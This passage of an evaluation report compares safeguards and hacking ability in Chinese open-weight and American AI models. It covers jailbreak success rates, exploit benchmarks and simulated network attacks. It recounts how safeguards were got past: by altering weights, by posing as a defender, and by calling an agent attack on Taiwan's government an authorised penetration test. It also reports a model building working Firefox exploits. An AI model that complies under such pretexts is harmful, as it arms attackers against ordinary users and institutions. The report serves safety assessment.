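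CAISI left the American models' filters on in its refusal tests, so its results reflect those filters as well as the models' training. This is the right comparison for someone choosing between downloading GLM-5.2 and paying for Claude. It doesn't measure how often Claude or GPT-5.5 would refuse without filters, or how GLM-5.2 behaves on Z.ai's own service.

The official evidence on Kimi K3's refusals is brief. UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations during their tests. Anzen Research, a little-known group that audited K3 after its weights were released, measured refusals and jailbreak resistance directly. Anzen warned that some of its refusal figures partly reflect the behaviour of the company hosting the model. If a host's filter blocks a request, a tester may record a refusal that would not occur when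 someone runs the downloaded model. Anzen has published its logs and settings, so others can check its work.

Anthropic, a competitor, ran the most publicised safeguard test of any Chinese model on GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic tried three ways of getting past its safeguards, with 50 simulated attempts each, and GLM-5.3 complied in 64%, 92% and 100% of them (Vonk, 2026, *Open weights, no brakes*). The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Before any alteration, GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests.

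Vonk explains that only the approach with the 64% success rate is possible through Claude's ordinary programming interface. The approach that succeeded every time required altering the model's weights, and the one that succeeded 92% of the time relied on a form of access that Anthropic doesn't offer. Claude's advantage in those two cases comes from Anthropic's control over access, so it doesn't show whether Claude's refusal training is better. The 64% result is a fairer comparison, and in that test Claude refused where GLM-5.3 usually complied.

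With 50 attempts, a rate of 64% has a margin of error of about 13 points. The margin may be wider if the attempts repeated a few scenarios, since they would then show how reliably an attack works in those scenarios rather than how well it works in general.

Anthropic wrote that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards". Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai says its protections distinguish harmful activity from fixing bugs, teaching cybersecurity and authorised testing. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners also took part in Z.ai's safety evaluation during the two-week delay. Vonk points out that Anthropic didn't mention the delay, and thinks both accounts can be true. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to refuse, but the refusals were easy to get around. "Without robust safeguards" would have been a fairer description.

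| Tester | Model | Complied when asked plainly | Complied under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco and University of Pennsylvania | DeepSeek R1 | Not reported | 100% |
| CAISI | DeepSeek R1-0528 | — | 94% |
| Struppek and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 98–100% |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (malicious hacking requests) | Low | Low |
| Fasano and colleagues; Vonk | GLM-5.3 | Under 10% | 64–100% |

The last column can't be used to rank the models, because the testers used different requests and attacks. For example, CAISI used public jailbreak prompts and Anthropic used stronger methods, so GLM-5.3 isn't necessarily easier to jailbreak than GLM-5.2.

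### How much refusals matter

When Cisco tested R1, some readers objected that the test measured censorship. They argued that a company building a product on an open model may prefer one that rarely refuses, and can add its own filters. One pointed out that Cisco was testing a research model, not a finished service. These objections were reasonable in early 2025, when a model's answer to a harmful question often added little to what a reader could find elsewhere.

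Weak refusals matter more now that models can do the harmful work themselves. If a model can't build a working exploit, its willingness to try does little harm. GLM-5.3 can build one, so its 64% compliance rate may be more dangerous than R1's 100%. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increase the abilities available to malicious actors, though they accept that defenders can also benefit from the model. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", meaning that a slightly weaker model can be more dangerous if it refuses less.

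One reply is that refusals in an open model hardly matter, because anyone with the weights can remove them. On this view, Z.ai could have doubled GLM-5.3's resistance to jailbreaks without making much difference to a capable criminal group.

This is right about capable groups but wrong about many other people. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, as Vonk notes, so most individuals will probably use it through a hosting company. They can't alter the weights on the company's servers, and if the company adds no filters, the model's trained refusals may be the only safeguard. Better refusals would make misuse harder for these users, who are likely to include many of the least skilled. The V4 result is also worrying for this reason, because the attacks worked on DeepSeek's own service and needed little expertise.

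This argument has a limit, because people who alter a model can share their version. Vonk reports that modified copies of GLM-5.3 appeared online within days. If a hosting company offers such a copy, even a user with no technical skill can avoid the original's refusals.

Another reply, that closed models get jailbroken too, is true. Cisco's attack worked on o1 about a quarter of the time, the American reference models in CAISI's evaluation complied with 8% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, and Conley and Chang found serious weaknesses in closed models over longer conversations. A low attack success rate does not prove that a closed model is safe, especially if the tester stopped after one attempt per request.

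A closed model's developer can respond when someone finds a jailbreak. For example, Anthropic invites security researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, and can then change the safeguards for all its users. But a jailbreak for a published model such as V4 keeps working indefinitely on copies people already have, as Struppek and colleagues point out.

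## Finding software flaws and building exploits

A jailbreak helps an attacker only if the model is capable of the task. Hacking involves several steps, and by August 2026 the best Chinese model had caught up with leading American models on the early steps but not the later ones.

### From a flaw to a working attack

Many of the most serious flaws in browsers and operating systems are mistakes in how a program handles memory. An attacker has to find such a mistake and an input that triggers it. Triggering it often only crashes the program, and turning the crash into control is harder. The attacker must first find a way to read or change memory that should be out of reach, then redirect which instruction the program runs next, and finally make the program run code of the attacker's choice. UK AISI and CAISI rate this last stage, arbitrary code execution, as the most severe outcome because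 it lets the attacker hijack the target.

An exploit is the code that carries out these steps. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most worried that Claude Mythos Preview could not only find complex flaws but also turn them into the building blocks of an exploit and join these into a complete attack. Anthropic restricted the model to selected organisations in April 2026.

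Building exploits used to require scarce specialists, which gave everyone else time to install security updates. Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 publicly known flaws took a month or more to exploit. Given 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview built eight exploits that ran code, without human help. A model that can do this shortens the time people have to install an update after its release.

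The main benchmarks test different parts of the process.

| Benchmark | What the model starts with | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, CTF-Archive-Diamond | A puzzle with a deliberate weakness | Break in and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag" |
| CVE-Bench | Software with a publicly catalogued flaw | Exploit the flaw |
| CyberGym | Real code and a description of a known flaw | Write an input that triggers the flaw |
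| ExploitGym | Software with a known flaw | Build a working exploit |
| ExploitBench | A flawed version of Chrome's V8 engine and the fix | Get as far as possible towards running its own code |

The first row contains capture-the-flag puzzles, which security students and professionals solve in competitions. They cover many skills, including code-breaking and attacks on websites, so a score doesn't show which steps a model is good at. Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench* explains that those two newer tests focus on turning a known weakness into a working exploit.

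ExploitBench gives partial credit by checking for 16 abilities on each of its 41 flaws, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the model's choice. A score of 32% therefore means that the model demonstrated 32% of the abilities on average, not that about a third of its attacks worked.

### DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM-5.2

In 2025 Chinese models were well behind OpenAI's GPT-5 on capture-the-flag puzzles. DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking each solved 40% of Cybench, compared with 74% for GPT-5. DeepSeek had improved quickly, from 17% with the original R1 to 36% with R1-0528. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking clearly better than V3.1 on CVE-Bench, with scores of 51% and 37%, while GPT-5 scored 66%.

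GLM-5.2 solved 39% of CTF-Archive-Diamond, the harder set that CAISI used in 2026, compared with an estimated 32% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 71% for GPT-5.5. CAISI said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out.

GLM-5.2 did worse at building exploits, scoring 21% on ExploitBench, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. The results suggest that solving the puzzles and building exploits require somewhat different abilities, because GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on the puzzles (71% to 66%) but trailed it by 16 points on ExploitBench.

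Kimi K3 scored 32% in the joint British and American test in July, ahead of GLM-5.2. K3's score was all partial credit, and it didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models did so on an average of 20.

K3's failure on all 41 tasks makes a true success rate above 7% on flaws like these unlikely, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the rate were 7%, the chance of failing all 41 tasks would be 0.93^41, or about 5%. A model that succeeded one time in 20 would still fail all of them about 12% of the time. These calculations treat the tasks as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, since the tasks all involve the same engine.

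This uncertainty doesn't affect the comparison with the leading models, which succeeded about half the time. It matters more for whether K3 could ever build a complete exploit. An attacker can try many flaws and needs only one success, so even a 5% success rate would be useful.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Z.ai's model card, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym and 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% on ExploitBench for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The two models share the same base, so all the improvement came from further training. Z.ai calls the hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But Axios reports that the company had also let the model practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments, so some improvement was intended.

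GLM-5.3 was level on CyberGym with Anthropic's most capable model at the time, which scored 83.8%. It was well behind that model's 78.0% on ExploitBench. Baptista and Chen attribute the Anthropic scores to Mythos 5, a version of Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, while Z.ai's card lists them under Fable 5.

Two government institutes have since tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, and their results broadly support Z.ai's. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI's assessment of 17 September found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. 日本時事新聞 reports that GLM-5.3 scored about 9.8 out of 16 points, or 61%, in CAISI's test. This is higher than Z.ai's own figure, but CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task. It is also higher than the 57% that CAISI gave Mythos Preview in July, but the two scores are comparable only if CAISI scored both models in the same way.

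Japan's AI Safety Institute gave GLM-5.3 8.34 points, or 52%, in its report of 30 October, generally allowing one attempt per task. GLM-5.3 reached the highest of five stages on eight flaws, and on seven of those it achieved arbitrary code execution. GLM-5.2 reached the highest stage on none and Opus 4.8 on one. The testing software ran the submitted code and checked what it did, so these are working exploits.

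| Tester | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | How it scored GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 54% | 24% | 40% | Combined results over three "revisions" of each task |
| CAISI | 61% | 21% | 38% | Best of three attempts |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 52% | 21% | 33% | One attempt |

Z.ai's figure for Kimi K3, 32.2%, also matches the 32% from UK AISI and CAISI. Z.ai apparently didn't run its competitors' models carelessly on this benchmark, even though developers have an incentive to do so.

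Seven successes out of 41 is 17%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 7% and 32%. Even the top of that range is well below the 49% that the strongest models achieved in the joint test of K3.

The Japanese institute nearly reached the opposite conclusion. In its first run, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 out of 16, below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The institute found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had never called the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so any exploits it built on those tasks earned no points. The institute then changed three settings that affected whether the model kept and could reread its earlier reasoning. GLM-5.3's score rose almost fourteenfold, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37. Because the institute changed all three at once, it can't tell which mattered most.

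The testers investigated because a new model had done worse than its predecessor. If the faulty set-up had produced a believable score, such as 4 points, they might have published it. Low scores for other models therefore deserve some suspicion, especially when testers had only a few days and limited access, as with Kimi K3. The Japanese institute warns that a failure under one set of conditions doesn't show that an open-weight model lacks an ability, because attackers can change the tools and settings too.

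Such findings go out of date quickly. On 2 October the institute had reported that advanced exploit-building had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It based that conclusion on GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.3 had already been available to download for more than five weeks.

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview and found them almost equal. GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, according to Fasano and colleagues. Telling 12% from 14% reliably would take about 4,400 independent attempts with each model, so the result can't rank them unless the sample was about that large. Mythos Preview was also five months old by then, so GLM-5.3 could nearly match it and still be far behind Mythos 5.

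GLM-5.3 looks weaker on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 points and reached the highest stage on 21 of the 41 flaws when Carnegie Mellon tested it with occasional hints from people, according to gentic.news. GLM-5.3's average in the Japanese test was 1.6 points lower, but it reached the highest stage on eight flaws. The hints and other differences in method may explain part of the gap. Still, GLM-5.3 seems closer to Mythos Preview in how far it usually gets than in how often it reaches the highest stage.

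GLM-5.3 is also cheap to run. The Japanese institute estimated that its run through all 41 tasks, which took about 74 hours of running time, would cost $679 at Z.ai's usage prices, or about $17 a task. Carnegie Mellon's run with Mythos Preview cost $36,428, more than 50 times as much, though the two institutions may not have run the same number of attempts. In Anthropic's study, the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in The Decoder. At these prices an attacker can afford many failed attempts, which makes a 12% success rate less of an obstacle.

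ExploitBench runs V8 by itself, so none of its results show that GLM-5.3 can break into an ordinary person's browser. A real attack would also have to get past Chrome's sandbox, a set of barriers around V8 meant to contain the damage if an attacker takes over one component. The V8 flaws in the test are already public, so the scores don't measure whether the model can find new ones.

### Why finding and exploiting come apart

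The gap between GLM-5.3's two main scores partly reflects what CyberGym measures. In the standard version, the model reads a description of a flaw and has to write an input that triggers it. As noze points out, this is different from finding flaws, which is what press reports say the benchmark tests. A model can be excellent at triggering a flaw it has been told about and still be mediocre at searching millions of lines of code for one that nobody has described.

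CyberGym also no longer separates the leading models well. In Z.ai's results, all eight models scored between 77% and 85%. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max scored 78.5%, slightly above Claude Opus 4.8. On ExploitGym, a harder test, Qwen completed only 26 of 869 tasks within six hours, while Opus 4.8 completed 120, more than four times as many. GLM-5.3 completed 130 and Anthropic's best model completed 247.

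Small differences in skill also compound over the steps of an exploit. Suppose an exploit needs five steps, and one model completes each step 90% of the time and another 70%. The first model would finish about 59% of its exploits and the second only 17%. On a one-step test, their scores would be much closer, at 90% and 70%.

Some of the ExploitGym gap reflects speed rather than skill. Z.ai adjusted the time limits for each model's normal output speed, assuming 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, so GLM-5.3 could write about as much in two hours as K3 could in six. In those times, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks and K3 completed 70, a smaller lead than the 105 to 36 in the two-hour results. The speed difference may not matter to an attacker who can wait.

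Memory of the code probably helps a model more with finding flaws than with exploiting them. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Sometimes the recalled code gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it only supported what the model had already worked out. A model that remembers the original code can spot a flaw by noticing what has changed, which wouldn't work on unfamiliar software.

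Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so memory doesn't explain why GLM-5.3 does well relative to them. But because models can remember public code, high scores on it may overstate how well they would do on a company's private code. Z.ai blocked web access during its CyberGym run and removed the records of past changes to the code, but neither precaution could remove what the model had already learned. Exploit tests have this problem too, since the fixes for known flaws are public and so are some exploits. But finished exploits are scarcer than fixes, so a model is less likely to have seen the whole answer.

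The gap in building exploits may not last. Z.ai's CyberGym score rose by 7 points and its ExploitBench score by 30 between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which were released two months apart. CyberGym left less room for improvement, but the ExploitBench gain is still very large for additional training on the same base model. Other Chinese developers could probably achieve a similar gain.

The table collects the results for the Chinese models, with three American models for comparison. The CyberGym scores and Mythos 5's ExploitBench score come from Z.ai's card.

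| Model | Cybench | CTF-Archive-Diamond | CyberGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 17% | — | — | — |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36% | — | — | — |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40% | — | — | — |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 40% | — | — | — |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | — | 32% (estimated) | 83% (August version) | — |
| GLM-5.2 | — | 39% | 77% | 21–24% |
| Kimi K3 | — | — | 80% | 32% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | — | — | 79% | — |
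| GLM-5.3 | — | — | 85% | 52–61% |
| GPT-5 | 74% | — | — | — |
| GPT-5.5 | — | 71% | — | 41% |
| Mythos 5 | — | — | 84% | 78% |

The little evidence on Qwen comes from a competitor, Z.ai, whose results put Qwen3.8-Max well behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 at building exploits. K3 completed 70 ExploitGym tasks in six hours, while Qwen completed 26. The speed adjustment doesn't explain this gap, because Z.ai assumed nearly the same speed for both models.

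### The case for defenders

A cheap model that software maintainers can run on their own machines could help them find flaws before attackers do. ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 together with OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for vulnerabilities.

Z.ai's main evidence is a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. They include flaws in operating systems, browser engines and network protocols, and Z.ai rated 1,097 of them medium-to-high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Antipov (2026), in *Китайская GLM-5.3 против Claude Mythos 5*, reports that Z.ai counted 107 as critical, that the oldest flaw dates from 1981 and that their average age is 26.6 years. He credits the GLM family of models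 with the discoveries, so GLM-5.3 may not have found all the flaws.

If the list is accurate, it is better evidence of real flaw-finding than CyberGym, because no one gave the models a description of each flaw. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) calls the vulnerabilities "verified" and lists Tsinghua and Nankai universities as partners in the work, along with security companies including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. These partners have the expertise to tell a real flaw from a false alarm, but they were working with Z.ai, so their involvement isn't independent confirmation. That would have to come from the maintainers of the 269 projects, when they accept the reports and publish fixes.

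A count of reported flaws means little until readers know who checked it and how, because verification can eliminate most raw results. According to noze, the paper that introduced CyberGym reported 759 crashes from a search for new flaws, and manual review confirmed only nine previously unknown vulnerabilities. At that rate, 2,436 raw crashes would yield about 29 flaws. That estimate is probably far too low for Z.ai's list, which has presumably been through much of this sorting already, and newer models probably raise fewer false alarms.

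Large totals of discovered vulnerabilities are at least plausible. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They also had months to work before anyone could download a comparable model. Z.ai also gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3, but their head start lasted less than two weeks.

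Finding a flaw with a model makes software safer only once somebody fixes it and users install the fix. Maintainers have to deal with every flaw, because attackers can run the same search and need only one that was overlooked. Thousands of AI-generated reports could overwhelm volunteer projects that already struggle to keep up.

The Japanese institute therefore suggests using exploit tests to decide which flaws to fix first. If a model has built a working exploit for a flaw, a security team would check whether its own systems contain that flaw and whether outsiders can reach them, then weigh this alongside the usual severity ratings. The institute hasn't yet tested whether this helps teams prioritize better. It also warns security teams not to postpone a fix merely because a model failed to exploit the flaw.

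## Attacking whole networks, and the size of the cyber gap

An exploit usually gives an attacker control of one program or one machine. To steal a company's records, the attacker still has to find other machines, collect passwords, move between parts of the network and reach the right server. By autumn 2026, Chinese models could sometimes do all of this in simulated networks, but much less reliably than the leading American models.

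### What a cyber range adds

A cyber range is a simulated network of machines, services and weaknesses that experts arrange into a chain of attack steps. The model usually starts with a foothold inside the network and has to work out the remaining steps by itself. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai et al., 2026), a paper from Fudan University, points out that most public benchmarks test isolated skills, such as solving capture-the-flag puzzles, and that there are few open ranges with many machines.

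Puzzles specify the target, but in a range the model must choose its own targets, keep track of which passwords work where, and recover from dead ends. Small differences in reliability also compound over many more steps than in exploit building. A model that gets through each step 93% of the time would complete 32 equally hard steps in about 10% of attempts, while a model that succeeds 99% of the time would do so in about 72%. This is only a rough illustration, because real steps vary in difficulty and models can retry them.

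### "The Last Ones"

UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a corporate network with four subnets (separate sections of the network) and about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. No defenders monitor the network. Testers give each model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

In their joint test in July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack once. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two completed the attack in six and seven of their ten attempts.

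K3's one success in ten attempts gives only a rough estimate of its true success rate. The usual 95% range runs from under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate were 45%, K3 would still have had about a 2.5% chance of succeeding no more than once, and if it were 0.25%, about a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once. K3's success could therefore have been a fluke, or the attack might work nearly half the time.

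The comparison with the leading models is firmer. If K3 were as reliable as the model that succeeded seven times, a result this lopsided against K3 would occur only about 1% of the time. The average steps, which draw on every attempt, also support the comparison. K3's nine failed attempts must have ended around step 15 on average. If the 28.5 figure covers the same two American models, their failures ended around step 22, so even their failed attacks got further than K3 usually did.

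Completing such an attack was rare only a few months earlier. GPT-5.5, released in April, was the second model to finish one of UK AISI's multi-step simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed "The Last Ones". The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

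GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, where it stalled. UK AISI says such results can't show whether a model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

### Irregular's attack scenarios

Irregular's results suggest that long plans were the larger problem. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GLM-5.2 was about as technically skilled as GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on shorter tasks, but it completed none of the multi-stage attacks in CyScenarioBench, which are based on real incidents. It often surveyed the network or managed an early break-in, then failed to carry the attack through.

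Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete one of these scenarios, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. At the end of 2025, every model with a public result had scored zero. Closed models began to succeed early in 2026, and K3 followed within months. K3 was also better than GLM-5.2 at keeping track of what it had already achieved and recovering from setbacks. Neither model had a confirmed success on Irregular's hardest test, open-ended research on real software.

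In October 2026, Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open-weight model. According to Pogorelec, GLM-5.3 used its foothold in one application to reach internal services, built alternative connections through the network and coordinated work on several machines. It also operated remote desktops automatically, repaired its own scripts when they failed, and refused none of the tasks.

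Succeeding "at least once" is a generous standard. As with repeated jailbreak attempts, the result depends on how many tries Irregular allowed, and the news reports don't include that number. GLM-5.3 can carry out some of these attacks, but the result doesn't show how reliably.

GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, but AsiaOne notes that the tests were not identical. The 23% and 90% scores are therefore not directly comparable. The difference is too large to be due to chance if the two sets were equally hard, but the true gap could be much smaller if Astra's set was easier. Astra is probably still the better attacker, given how American models did on "The Last Ones".

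### How many months behind?

Testers have put the cyber lag anywhere from four months to more than seven.

| Source | Chinese model | Closest closed model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, separate tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| UK AISI, separate tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| UK AISI, "The Last Ones" | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |
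| UK AISI, "The Last Ones" | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI (in AsiaOne) | GLM-5.3 | Not reported | About 4 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7, counting back from October |

UK AISI's estimate of the gap depends on the type of task. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tests of separate skills, such as reverse engineering and code-breaking, but nearly seven months behind on the range "The Last Ones". The easiest short tests suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, the hardest suit an expert with over ten years' experience, and the lag was four months at every level of difficulty. UK AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. But Irregular found the same pattern with different tests, so the longer lag on whole attacks is probably real.

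UK AISI's headline figure of four to seven months understates how far DeepSeek V4 Pro is behind the frontier. On "The Last Ones", V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and wasn't a leading cyber model even then. V4 was therefore more than seven months behind the frontier on that test.

The lag was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, according to UK AISI's internal tests. It has since clearly shrunk on individual tasks. The evidence that it has shrunk on whole attacks is weaker, because GLM-5.2's lag of nearly seven months is within the earlier range.

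CAISI also rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, which agrees with UK AISI's result on separate tasks. For GLM-5.3, which came out two months later, CAISI again estimated a lag of about four months. Four months before August is April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed two of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. UK AISI had warned in July that it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would repeat those jumps, and GLM-5.3 came close to doing so a month later.

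Epoch AI's estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry and a colleague, is longer than CAISI's mostly because it uses a different starting date. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Those two GPT models were six to seven months old when Epoch AI published the comparison in October. They were only four to five months old when GLM-5.3 came out in August, which is close to CAISI's estimate.

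The lag at release measures how quickly Chinese developers catch up, while the lag counted back from today measures how old the best freely available hacking ability is. The second figure grows by a month every month until somebody releases a better open model.

The measured gap also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch AI's index, so GLM-5.3 still hadn't matched it by October, six months after Mythos Preview's release. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, so measuring GLM-5.3 against that trend would give a shorter lag than measuring it against the best model available at the time. By October the frontier had advanced further, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scoring 171.

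Epoch AI's index draws mostly on tests of exploit building, so it gives little evidence about attacks on whole networks. Mantell and Stewart also caution that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which had about four months to use it before GLM-5.3 arrived. A hospital or small company outside the programme had no such head start with Mythos Preview, although it could use GPT-5.5. Measuring the lag from a restricted release therefore overstates how long most defenders had to prepare with that model.

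An older estimate also falls in the middle of the range. A study that measured the length of hacking tasks models can complete put GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, 5.7 months behind frontier closed models, according to a newsletter summary carried by 4o4-ai.

A fair estimate of the lag at release is four to five months for separate hacking tasks. The lag on whole-network attacks was probably seven months or more for V4 and GLM-5.2. It may have shrunk since then, because K3 and GLM-5.3 both did better than GLM-5.2 on long attacks.

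### What the ranges leave out

UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They don't claim more because "The Last Ones" is easier than a well-run network. It has no defenders or security software to stop the model, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers also built in a route to the goal, which a real network may not have.

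These omissions make repeated attempts look more useful than they are. If K3 really succeeds 10% of the time, ten attempts would give an attacker a 65% chance of at least one success. Attempts are also cheap. UK AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But while a failed attempt in a range only uses up tokens, one on a real network might alert the defenders, who could then close the route.

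In other ways, ranges understate the danger. The model works alone on a range, but a skilled criminal could help it past the step where it stalls. An attacker could also use more than 100 million tokens or adapt the model to hacking. UK AISI didn't tune its set-up for the open models, and says its results probably underestimate their abilities slightly.

Ranges that begin with a foothold also leave out the first break-in. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested one way to break in, against current versions of the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes the code for security fixes before users receive the update. Ament and colleagues had GLM-5.3 study these fixes, work out the flaws behind them, and build a web page that exploited them. The page would have copied a file from the computer of anyone who visited it in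 Firefox, even if they clicked nothing.

The attack worked on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers had spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment, so the first attack was far more expensive than the later ones. Attacks on the most recent versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

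This is stronger evidence of real danger than a benchmark score, because GLM-5.3 defeated the protections of a browser people were using at the time. Neither Z.ai nor any other provider blocked the work, which the researchers had described to the model as a security exercise. A similar effort against Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't find that failure very reassuring, since better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed.

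Stealing a file or a saved password is only the start of a network attack. GLM-5.3 has managed a break-in and, in simulations, some of the later stages, but in separate tests.

### Use in real attacks

The most direct evidence that states use Chinese models for hacking comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese company that tracks hackers. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) recounts the company's findings, which Bloomberg reported in August. Hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese state used DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and malware development, and their attack volume more than doubled. The models wrote exploit code and collected a thousand IP addresses. TeamT5's chief analyst called DeepSeek "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails".

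The timing doesn't prove that the models caused the increase, since the groups may have been expanding anyway. More attacks also don't necessarily mean more successful ones. The groups reportedly used the models for separate steps in an attack, which is where Chinese models perform best in the tests.

In a more alarming case in early July, attackers ran up to eight AI agents against Taiwan's government for four days. The agents mapped 21 systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, according to the Israeli security company Dream, whose findings Lee also describes. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by calling the operation an authorised penetration test. Dream couldn't determine which model they used, so it may not have been Chinese. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that an AI agent had targeted government agencies, but didn't report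 any disruption.

The evidence on criminals is thinner. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that soon after GLM-5.2 came out, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak it. In one jailbreak, the user simply claimed to want to protect a company from password-guessing attacks. These discussions show that hackers were interested in the model, but not that they had used it in successful attacks. Baker added that many of the AI-written exploits and malware researchers had found in use weren't very good, and that most hackers still lacked the skill to use AI to expand their operations greatly.

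Some security professionals already rate GLM-5.2 much higher. Travis Lanham, the founder of Armadin, told Axios that it could move through a network and combine exploits "the way an elite human attack would". That is hard to reconcile with its failure to complete any of Irregular's multi-stage attacks, although a skilled person working with the model might do better.

A lack of documented cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, cites two detailed accounts of attackers using AI agents to run much of an operation. Both came from Anthropic, which can see how people use its hosted models. Nobody can monitor GLM-5.2 this way when a criminal runs it on their own server. Lee adds that Chinese developers don't report criminal use of their models, so even misuse of their hosted services may never become public.

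## Biological and chemical weapons tests

Evaluators cannot safely test for biological weapons capability directly, the way they test hacking by checking whether a model can break into a simulated network, so they rely on indirect evidence. Knowledge tests measure whether a model answers hard laboratory questions correctly. Refusal tests measure whether it answers sensitive questions at all. Uplift trials measure how much better people do at a task with a model than with other tools, such as the internet.

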